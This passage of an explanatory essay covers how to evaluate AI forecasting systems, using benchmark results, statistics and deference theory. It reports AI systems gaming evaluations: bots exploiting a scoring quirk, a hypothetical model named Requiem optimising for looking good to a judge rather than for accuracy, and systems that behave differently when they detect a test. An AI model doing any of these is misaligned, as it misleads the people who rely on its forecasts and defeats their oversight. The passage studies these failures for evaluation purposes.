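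The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. If people and current systems answer the same questions in that round, they can be compared directly instead of through a chain of older models.

### Copying the market price

Tournament entrants on ForecastBench receive a recent market price with each market question, and they can score well just by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. This helps explain why GPT-4.5 was ahead of newer models on market questions.

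Seeing the market price greatly improves a weak forecaster's score. ForecastBench runs its own basic models both with and without the price. Dominus reports that they typically got a Brier Index of 51.5 without it, close to the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

Good Judgment argues that the top systems may also be repackaging market prices, and that nobody has checked. A high correlation between a system's forecasts and market prices can't settle this, because an independent forecaster as good as the market would also tend to agree with it. Whether the system beats the market is more informative. Copying the price on the due date gives an adjusted score of zero, so a system can't beat that price by copying it.

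Dominus made this comparison for 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%.

Dominus is slightly too harsh in describing the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown. The scores use the price on the due date, and the price in the instructions was ten days older. Where both were available, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant that resubmitted the price it was shown would therefore have scored about 0.008 worse than the newer one, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than that. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the older price would have.

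Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market. Cassi's system scored better than the market by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests, but Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary because the July dispute had already singled out these two. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for leading the same leaderboard, and much of the data in the August test had already contributed to that lead. If the system's advantage over the market is real, it did more than copy the benchmark's prices, though it could have copied a more accurate market on the same event.

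A forecast that doesn't beat the market price can still be useful if it contains information the price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research tested for this by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together, and measuring how much the forecast improved the average logarithmic score. The improvement was about 0.001 for the benchmark's regular lineup of models, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, but that figure comes from one round with 23 people and 56 questions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The regular lineup also excludes elaborate systems such as Cassi's. Systems submitted by outside developers did somewhat better, but Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, calls that result fragile.

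Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. An AI system matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut came, but a forecast of 100% gets the best score on any single event that happens. The test also covers fewer than twenty decisions, because the Federal Reserve schedules only eight a year.

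### Professionals against teams of bots

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The spring 2026 tournament in its FutureEval series had 173 AI entrants, called bots, and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 of those questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that time.

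Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. On yes-or-no questions, the bot team and the professional team each used the median of their members' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the two teams using the peer-score formula. A lead of 20 points on yes-or-no questions means that the losing team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the winning team did. For a lead of 1.25 points, the difference is about 1%.

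| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The result for the second quarter of 2025 was very unlikely to be luck, as Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. Within a year the lead had nearly vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, and the approximate interval in the last row is calculated from that value. Good Judgment's July reply had cited Metaculus's statement that professionals led every competition "by a large margin", but that statement was out of date once Metaculus published the spring results in September.

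In spring, the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the others, although Metaculus cautions that these groups are small. Some bots had also found a trick for questions whose answers had to be whole numbers but were scored as continuous. They could raise their scores by putting all their probability on narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which people entering forecasts by hand could not easily do. Metaculus converted such questions to a format in which the trick does not work.

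The team results don't show that a single bot is as good as a single professional. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In summer, four did, and six of the top ten individual forecasters were professionals. The flood agency would probably buy one system, not the median of ten, so the team result slightly overstates how well AI would do for it. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the selected ten trailed by 0.26.

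### How many questions a comparison needs

A p-value of 0.41 or 0.935 does not show that two forecasters are equally good. A test with very few questions will almost always produce a high p-value, even if one forecaster is much better. How large a difference a test can detect depends on how much luck affects its result.

Suppose two systems answer the same questions, and for each question the agency subtracts one system's Brier score from the other's. The average of these paired differences estimates the gap between the systems. If s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how widely they vary, and g is the true gap, the number of independent questions needed is about

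n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / g)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size g. If s is 0.15 and the agency wants to detect a gap of 0.01, n is (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42², or about 1,760 questions. With its 100 occasions, the agency could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.042. That is enough to tell a good system from a constant guess of 50%, but not to choose between two good systems.

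Halving the standard deviation cuts the required number of questions to a quarter. Two systems that both stay close to the market price will differ less from question to question, so a smaller test can separate them.

Questions with related outcomes provide less evidence than their number suggests. One storm may raise ten rivers at once, and a system that misjudges the storm will be wrong about all ten. If the paired differences come in clusters of m questions, with correlation r within each cluster, the agency must multiply n by

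1 + (m − 1)r.

For clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this multiplies the number of questions required by 2.8, from about 1,760 to about 4,900. ForecastBench can provide that many in ten rounds, but its questions about share prices over the same weeks are also related. Having many systems answer the same questions doesn't help either. Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts, and Vaticinus Research 370,972, but the number of separate questions was in the low thousands at most.

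On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi led the superforecasters by about 0.005 in August. Combining the uncertainty that Dominus reports for each gives a 95% interval from a lead of about 0.029 for Cassi to one of about 0.020 for the superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 was also 0.020, and Bastani and colleagues noted that this made GPT-4.5's score 25% worse than the superforecasters'. The market-question results therefore don't rule out a human advantage as large as the one the institute reported nine months before it announced parity.

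A season of FutureEval also has too few questions to reliably detect a small lead. The spring interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons at 99 questions each, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A tester can find good evidence that two forecasters are nearly equal by choosing in advance the largest gap that would not matter in practice, then checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within that gap in either direction. The spring interval runs from a lead of 2.37 points for the bots to a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals. If Metaculus had decided beforehand that a five-point gap was too small to matter, it could have concluded that the two teams were about equally accurate. Metaculus correctly says that the result "should not be confused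 with a tie", but the interval does rule out anything like the previous year's 20-point lead.

### Picking the best of many entrants

The winner of a large competition is usually worse than its score suggests. Suppose 100 equally accurate systems each answer 100 questions, and luck typically moves a system's Brier score by 0.015. If their luck is independent, the top scorer will on average appear about 0.038 better than it is. Entrants that use similar models and answer the same questions share much of their luck, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

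A survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat their ForecastBench score. Some worry that a system could do so by luck, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who answered that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Developers can also submit several versions of a system and publicize whichever does best.

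Success stories raise the same problem when nobody knows how many people tried. Astral Codex Ten mentions a founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone with no skill who kept betting everything at fair odds would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing as well. If a few hundred thousand people bet this way, several would succeed. The founder's result would be strong evidence of skill if it came from thousands of small, unrelated bets, but much weaker evidence if it came from a few large ones.

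A high rank can also reflect who else took part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in a public contest in spring 2026, in the top 3%. Only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the bottom half of that group. By August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, despite working with a company whose AI finished third in the spring.

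The best way to avoid mistaking luck for skill is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. FutureEval does this when it picks the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer. It also ranks individual bots by their total peer score instead of their average, since a high average over a few questions is more likely to be luck. One spring bot had an average high enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions.

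The flood agency could do this on a small scale. If ten vendors compete in one season, the agency can compare the best two again the next season. The winner's second score will probably be worse than its first, but it will be a fairer estimate of the winner's forecasting skill.

### Gambling on related outcomes

Forecasters get their best expected score under a proper scoring rule by being honest, but they can sometimes improve their chance of finishing first by being dishonest. Suppose the ten vendors compete on 100 questions. Thirty of these are about whether particular rivers will flood, and all 30 rivers will flood if a storm turns inland and none will if it doesn't. The storm has a 60% chance of turning inland. Nine vendors honestly forecast 60% for each river, and the tenth forecasts 100%. All ten give the same forecasts on the other 70 questions.

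If the storm turns inland, the honest vendors score 0.16 on the 30 rivers and the gambler scores 0, which puts the gambler 0.048 ahead over all 100 questions. If the storm stays at sea, the honest vendors score 0.36 on the rivers and the gambler scores 1, which puts it 0.192 behind overall. The gambler's expected score is 0.048 worse than the honest vendors', but it finishes first 60% of the time.

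The gamble works because the 30 outcomes move together. If each river had an independent 60% chance of flooding, about 12 would stay below their marks, and the gambler would almost certainly lose. A vendor that can enter twice doesn't need luck, because it can forecast 100% for every river in one entry and 0% in the other, and one of them is certain to finish first.

The same thing can happen without anyone trying to cheat. If some entrants are overconfident in different directions, those whose forecasts happen to match events will get the best scores. The winner of a single season is therefore more likely than the typical entrant to be overconfident.

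Metaculus gave some related questions less weight in the bots' part of the spring tournament. It found that the same ten bots would have led without these weights, with eighth and tenth place swapped. The flood agency could limit each vendor to one entry and count the storm as one question instead of 30. The gambler's possible lead would then fall from 0.048 to about 0.002, and ordinary differences on the other 70 questions would usually outweigh it.

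## Whether the score carries over to harder questions

The flood agency tested its system on whether rivers would pass their marks within a week. Its most expensive decision is whether to build a permanent flood wall, which depends on how often the river will flood over the next forty years. It may also want to know the chance that the dam upstream, which has never failed, will do so. Testers seldom ask such questions because they need ones that resolve soon and clearly. The agency therefore has to judge how far a good score on weekly floods justifies trusting the system's forecasts about the river over forty years and the dam.

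### Longer horizons

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) contrasts two questions: whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October, and whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. The first is easier because little can change in a few weeks.

Accuracy usually falls as the horizon lengthens, but it falls more for some forecasters than for others. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models' forecasts with prediction-market prices at different times before questions resolved. Both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models were more accurate than the market at longer horizons, but the market overtook them close to resolution because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

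Even a small difference in timing can change how models rank. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored models' forecasts of economic figures that were about to come out, on a scale where zero means matching the consensus of professional forecasters. The top two models swapped places when the score used the median of each model's forecasts from about a day before release instead of its final forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below a simple statistical model that extrapolates from past figures.

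These tests cover hours and days, while the agency's wall has to last for decades. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests training highly capable models only on old data. Researchers could train a model only on text written through 2006, have it forecast the next twenty years, and score those forecasts today. That would avoid leakage through training, but much less text was available by then, so the model might be weaker than the one the agency wants to use.

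Testers can also score predictions about the steps toward a distant outcome. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model estimates when AI will match human abilities, partly from the growth of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a related model by Tom Davidson against data from 2020 to 2025. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A check like this can expose a bad input years before the outcome is known, but it can't confirm that enough computing power would produce human-level AI, which is the more doubtful part of the forecast.

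A record of long-range forecasts can also mislead people who score it too soon. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 100 towns a 30% chance of a serious flood within ten years. If 30 towns flood, at an even pace, six will have flooded after two years. Those six questions will have resolved as "yes", but none can resolve as "no" until the ten years are up. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time.

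*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had resolved with their scheduled dates still in the future, but including them raised how often events happened at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Testers can avoid the bias by leaving each question out of the record until its scheduled date, even if they already know the answer.

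### Other subjects

An average score across many subjects can hide large errors in individual ones. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an October 2026 study of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, covering twelve subjects. Overall, events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. But *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

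Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time in one subject and 80% in another, a record with equal numbers of these forecasts from each subject looks perfectly calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that pooling subjects can hide such differences.

Those studies concern crowds of people. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that language models' forecasting ability also varies with the subject and with how the question is worded. Giving the models news articles made them more accurate in some subjects. In others it made them less accurate, partly because they gave too much weight to rumors and recent events.

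The agency should therefore ask vendors for separate scores on the subjects it cares about, though these scores will be less certain because each is based on fewer questions. If a vendor splits 500 questions evenly among twelve subjects, each subject gets about 42. Assuming the same variation between questions as in the earlier calculation, the smallest difference in Brier score that can be reliably detected with 42 questions is about 0.065.

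### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have done especially badly on AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by that summer. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in which its AI agents solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

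*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares outcomes with forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Todd joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members, but still underestimated it on two major benchmarks.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
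| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

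AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. According to Todd, however, AI experts did somewhat better than superforecasters and the general public, who underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters were among the least accurate on AI despite having the best records in geopolitics.

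Alexander reports that some experts don't consider this an anomaly. Calibrated forecasters should sometimes be surprised, and surprises that share a cause will happen together. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 5% chance each. If the events are independent, three or more will happen only about 1% of the time. If all ten depend on whether AI improves faster than expected, they may all happen together 5% of the time, so ten misses would be little more evidence of poor calibration than one.

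Todd's account gives this reply some support. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. A single wrong judgment about the trend made all of those forecasts too low.

The bias toward early outcomes also affects some of the comparisons. When Todd wrote in October, events could already have proved a forecast for the end of 2026 too low, but could hardly have proved one too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath.

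The reply also becomes less convincing each time the error is repeated. A shared cause can explain many misses in one year, but forecasters should learn from them and be about as likely to err in the other direction the next year. If they did, they would underestimate progress four years in a row only about 6% of the time. The agency would be right to suspect that these forecasters still underestimate AI progress, but this would give it no reason to distrust their election forecasts.

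Skill at forecasting AI does not transfer well in the other direction either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then systems of cooperating AI agents. It also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological zones, neither of which happened as described. *AI 2027*, a later scenario Kokotajlo helped write, has been roughly right about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

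Nardo argues that forecasters could predict the technology by extending steady trends, but that this method cannot predict whether the United States and China will negotiate. The explanation is plausible, though two scenarios by overlapping groups are a small sample. If a forecaster built a record using a method that suits one subject, that record gives little reason to trust the forecaster on questions where the method doesn't apply.

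### Rare and unprecedented events

The agency's question about the dam is harder to test, because dams almost never fail. Suppose a system gives each of 100 dams a 0.1% chance of failing this year, and the true chance is 1%. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that no dam fails. The system would then have an almost perfect Brier score despite underestimating the chance of failure tenfold.

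A longer record would reveal the mistake only slowly, since it adds just 0.000081 to the system's expected Brier score. The mistake worsens the expected logarithmic score by more, about 0.014 per forecast, but the agency would still need to see some failures to detect it. The effect on the agency's budget is much larger. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million per dam per year, but the agency would budget only $1 million.

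An event with no precedent has no past frequency to compare with the forecast. The agency can still test the system on more common steps toward a failure, such as extreme rainfall or a blocked spillway. Good forecasts of each step would be some reason to trust the system's forecast for the dam, but they would not show that it had accounted for every way a dam can fail or had combined the steps correctly.

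### Questions that never resolve

Some questions never get a clear answer. When Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, the system gave a 7% chance and included a warning that the rate might be impossible to measure. If so, nobody will be able to score the forecast even in 2040.

Other questions depend on terms that people define differently. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists at least five definitions of human-level AI. Two forecasters who predict it fifteen years apart may expect the same events and differ only in how they define the term. Karkar and Chopra include "definition drift" among language models' failures, in which a model answers a question using a different meaning of one of its terms.

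The agency can make some vague questions testable by rewriting them. "Will the town become less safe?" could become "Will floodwater enter more than 50 homes in any one year before 2035?" But a precise question can leave out what the agency cares about. The town might never cross that threshold and still become less safe because its only evacuation road keeps flooding.

A forecaster is also harder to train on questions without clear answers. Forethought points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has built a powerful technology than whether it correctly forecast that releasing the technology would cause a catastrophe. A system may therefore get plenty of training on tasks with quick, clear results but little useful feedback on the questions where people most need its advice.

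### When training rewards only quick results

Weak feedback could produce a forecaster whose predictions about next week are accurate but whose predictions about next year only sound convincing. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, illustrates this with an imaginary model named Requiem. In 2032, Requiem's forecasts for the next week or two are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best people. Its three-month forecast of an election has even more polished reasoning but proves to be poor. Requiem also misses events during those three months that its short-range record suggests it should have predicted.

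This happened because Requiem's training always rewarded the model soon after it answered. If a question resolved within about a month, the developers could base the reward on the outcome. For longer questions, they used another model's immediate judgment of how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast short questions accurately, but on long ones it learned to write answers that looked good to the other model. It may have been capable of a better three-month forecast, but its training didn't reward accuracy on questions that long.

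The post proposes replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. In August the model predicts what it will forecast in September, in September it predicts what it will forecast in October, and in October it forecasts the election. The developers score each forecast a month later. For example, the model might give a candidate a 60% chance in August, 70% in September and 80% in October, and the candidate might then win.

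| Date | What the model predicts | Prediction | Result a month later | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its September forecast | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
| September 7 | Its October forecast | 70% | 80% | 0.01 |
| October 7 | Whether the candidate wins | 80% | The candidate wins (100%) | 0.04 |

This could work because every reward arrives within a month, so even a model that cares only about quick rewards has a reason to forecast the election as well as it can. In October the model does best by stating the candidate's true chance of winning. In September it does best by stating the average of the forecasts it might give in October. If those forecasts are honest, their average is the candidate's chance given what is known in September. The same reasoning applies in August.

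The last forecast in the chain has to be scored against the real outcome. Otherwise, the model could answer 50% every month and predict its own later answers perfectly. So the developers must still control the rewards when the question resolves, and they must have a sound way to measure the outcome. Arun gives the example of asking which method will best detect misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. If the developers judge the methods on artificial test cases, the model will be rewarded for recommending whichever does best on those cases, even if that method would miss real misalignment.

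A consistent bias can also grow along the chain. If the model is rewarded slightly for optimism as well as for accuracy, it may add five percentage points at each link. In October it would say 85% when the true chance is 80%. In September it would have to predict that inflated number and would add another five points, so after three links the bias is 15 points. Arun calculates that this bias grows exponentially when the logarithmic score is used. Training should reduce it, because each inflated forecast is penalized for missing the next one. A lack of knowledge about the election does not build up this way, because it affects only the final forecast.

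Arun also warns against training another AI system to get favorable forecasts, because that system might learn to tamper with the measurements behind them. The method also fails if the forecasts influence the outcome, or if the model doesn't believe that the developers will score its forecasts later. It would not help with a model that wants to please its users rather than earn rewards.

The post makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether current forecasters have Requiem's problem or whether the chain would fix it. The agency can still look for the warning sign by asking, alongside a ten-year question, about intermediate events that will resolve within weeks or months. If the system forecasts similar events well when asked about them alone but repeatedly gets them wrong in its long-range reasoning, the agency should distrust the long-range forecast.

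### Checking forecasts against one another

The agency can also check the system's forecasts for contradictions without waiting for outcomes. If the system gives a 50% chance that a river will flood and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't, at least one answer is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) introduces ten tests of this kind and a way to score them on a common scale.

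Their main score treats the forecasts as prices for bets. Someone who sold a $1 bet on a flood for 50 cents and a $1 bet on no flood for 60 cents would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, whatever the river did. Paleka and colleagues calculate the guaranteed profit in a standard type of automated betting market, where prices move as people trade. If a is the probability given to an event and b the probability given to its opposite, the profit is

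−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The formula gives zero when a and b add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it gives about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a test. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, it gives about 0.057. The result is larger because a few percentage points matter more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Other tests involve more questions. For example, the chance that a storm turns inland, multiplied by the chance of a flood if it does, should equal the chance that both happen. A second scoring method measures how far a set of answers is from those a consistent forecaster would give, allowing for some random variation.

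Paleka and colleagues ran these tests on forecasters built from eight language models available in 2024 and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 with the betting method and 0.85 with the other method. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.49 and 0.66. The multiplication test did best with the betting method, with correlations of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The test of an event against its opposite was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

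Some of this correlation is probably because stronger models are better in general. But errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores on the two sets of questions, so the consistency tests seem to measure something beyond general ability. The sample was small and the models are now old. It is still unclear whether the tests can distinguish today's best forecasters, which differ much less in accuracy.

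A consistent forecaster can be badly wrong. Someone who said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a 95% chance of not doing so, passed the simplest consistency test. A system that answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests without using any information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the tests they had targeted, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other tests or more accurate.

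Consistency tests are therefore most useful for finding faults. If a system gives incompatible answers about floods in 2050, the agency has a reason to distrust them now, but compatible answers only rule out one kind of mistake. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years.

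### Behaving differently in a test

All these methods assume that the system answers test questions the same way it answers real ones. A capable system might recognize a test and answer more carefully than it does in daily use, or less carefully. Arun notes that a model that thinks it is only in an evaluation, with no later reward for accuracy, may give whatever answer it expects to look good.

The agency can make this less likely by sending test questions in the same form and through the same software as its daily requests. It should also keep scoring the system after starting to rely on it, using the staff's own forecasts to tell whether the questions have become harder. These precautions work only for questions that resolve, and a capable system may be able to detect which of its answers nobody will check.

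## Deciding how far to rely on the forecasts

The flood agency now has a score for its system and some idea of which questions the score covers. It still has to choose between the system's forecast of 80% for the river this morning and its staff's forecast of 40%.

### The deference principle

Philosophers have a simple rule for taking an expert's word on a probability. My probability for an event, given that the expert's probability is x, should be x:

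P(event | expert's probability is x) = x.

If the agency accepts this rule for its system, it should replace the 40% with the system's 80%. The obvious reason to accept the rule is a calibrated record. The system gave 80% on 50 occasions, and the river passed its mark on 40 of them. If this morning is like those occasions, 80% is the right probability.

The record alone doesn't settle the matter. With 40 floods in only 50 occasions, the long-run frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The record is also an average over every morning on which the system forecast 80%, while the agency wants the chance of a flood on this particular morning, given everything its staff know. If the staff have relevant information that the system lacks, that chance can differ from 80% even when the system is perfectly calibrated.

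The rule also leads to a contradiction when experts doubt their own standing. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest. For example, the agency might want to defer to whichever of two systems is better informed, while the first system gives itself a 90% chance of being that one. When the agency supposes that the first system is better informed, it must be certain of that. But the rule tells it to adopt all of that system's probabilities, including the 90%. It can't do both, so under this rule nobody could defer to a modest expert.

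Dorst and colleagues replace the rule with a test about decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a weaker rule about beliefs, which they call Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, your own estimate should then be at least t. It doesn't have to match the expert's exactly.

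*local trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain at 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Your own probability is 40%. When Alice says 75%, you believe 70%, because she is a little overconfident there. When you learn only that she said 75% or more, you believe 75%, which implies that she says 75% five times as often as 100%. Suppose that covering a market stall costs $72 and rain on an uncovered stall does $100 of damage. Over six days on which Alice says 75% or more, you would expect to lose $450 if you followed your own 40% and never covered the stall, $432 if you covered it whenever Alice's probability exceeded 72%, and $422 if you read her 75% as 70% and so covered it only when she said 100%. Alice forecasts better than you do, but you can still save money by correcting for her overconfidence.

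Dorst and colleagues also show that you should let an expert decide for you exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. The reasonable measures are the proper scoring rules and their extension to estimates of quantities. Doing better on one measure is not enough, as they show by constructing an expert whom you expect to have a better Brier score than you on every question, but whose probabilities you should not always use. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) develops the result for measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

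### Equal scores, unequal value

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can lead an agency to different decisions. In a simple example, half of the agency's cases have a true risk of 10% and the other half have a true risk of 30%. A loss costs 10 and preventing it costs 2, so prevention pays when the risk is above 20%. Forecaster D reports 10% for the low-risk cases and 18% for the high-risk ones, while Forecaster E reports 10% and 42%. Both are exactly right about the low-risk cases and off by 12 percentage points on the high-risk ones, so both have an expected Brier score of 0.157.

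An agency that follows D never acts, and loses 2.0 per case on average. An agency that follows E pays 2 in each high-risk case and expects to lose 1 in each low-risk case, for an average of 1.5. The ranking depends on the cost of prevention:

| Cost of prevention | Act above | Average cost following D | Average cost following E | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
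| 2 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | 35% | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A forecasting error costs money only when the threshold for acting lies between the forecast and the true risk. D's error costs money at thresholds between 18 and 30%, and E's at thresholds between 30 and 42%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. If the loss is 1, the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk is twice the average avoidable cost across all thresholds from 0 to 100%. Other proper scoring rules give some thresholds more weight. Dorst and colleagues therefore need every measure to agree before they recommend deferring on every decision.

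Only a few thresholds matter to the agency. It raises barriers when a forecast is above 60%, so it can add up what following each forecaster at that threshold would have cost over its 100 occasions. It should keep the Brier score too, because the total cost depends only on which side of 60% each forecast fell. The agency can also use the record to correct D's forecasts, as it can with those of the overconfident forecaster C. Reading D's 18% as 30% would make D as useful as E.

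These calculations assume that the agency applies its own costs. If it lets the system choose the action, the priorities built into the system also matter. Suppose a system forecasts the risks perfectly but recommends prevention whenever the risk exceeds 5%, because its vendor fears blame for any loss. It would recommend prevention in every case, at a cost of 2 each, so its forecasts would save the agency nothing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that, in general, expecting an expert to be more accurate is not enough reason to delegate decisions to it if its values differ from one's own. The agency can avoid much of this problem by buying probabilities and setting the threshold for prevention itself.

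### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what users should do with their own reasons once a system has proved more reliable than they are. One position, which Lange (2025) calls AI Preemptionism in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that the system's output should replace the user's reasons. The argument for it, which Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski made about human authorities, is that if the system has been right more often than its users, mixing in their own judgment will tend to make them less accurate. Lange defends a "total evidence" view, on which users should treat the output as a weighty reason and combine it with their own.

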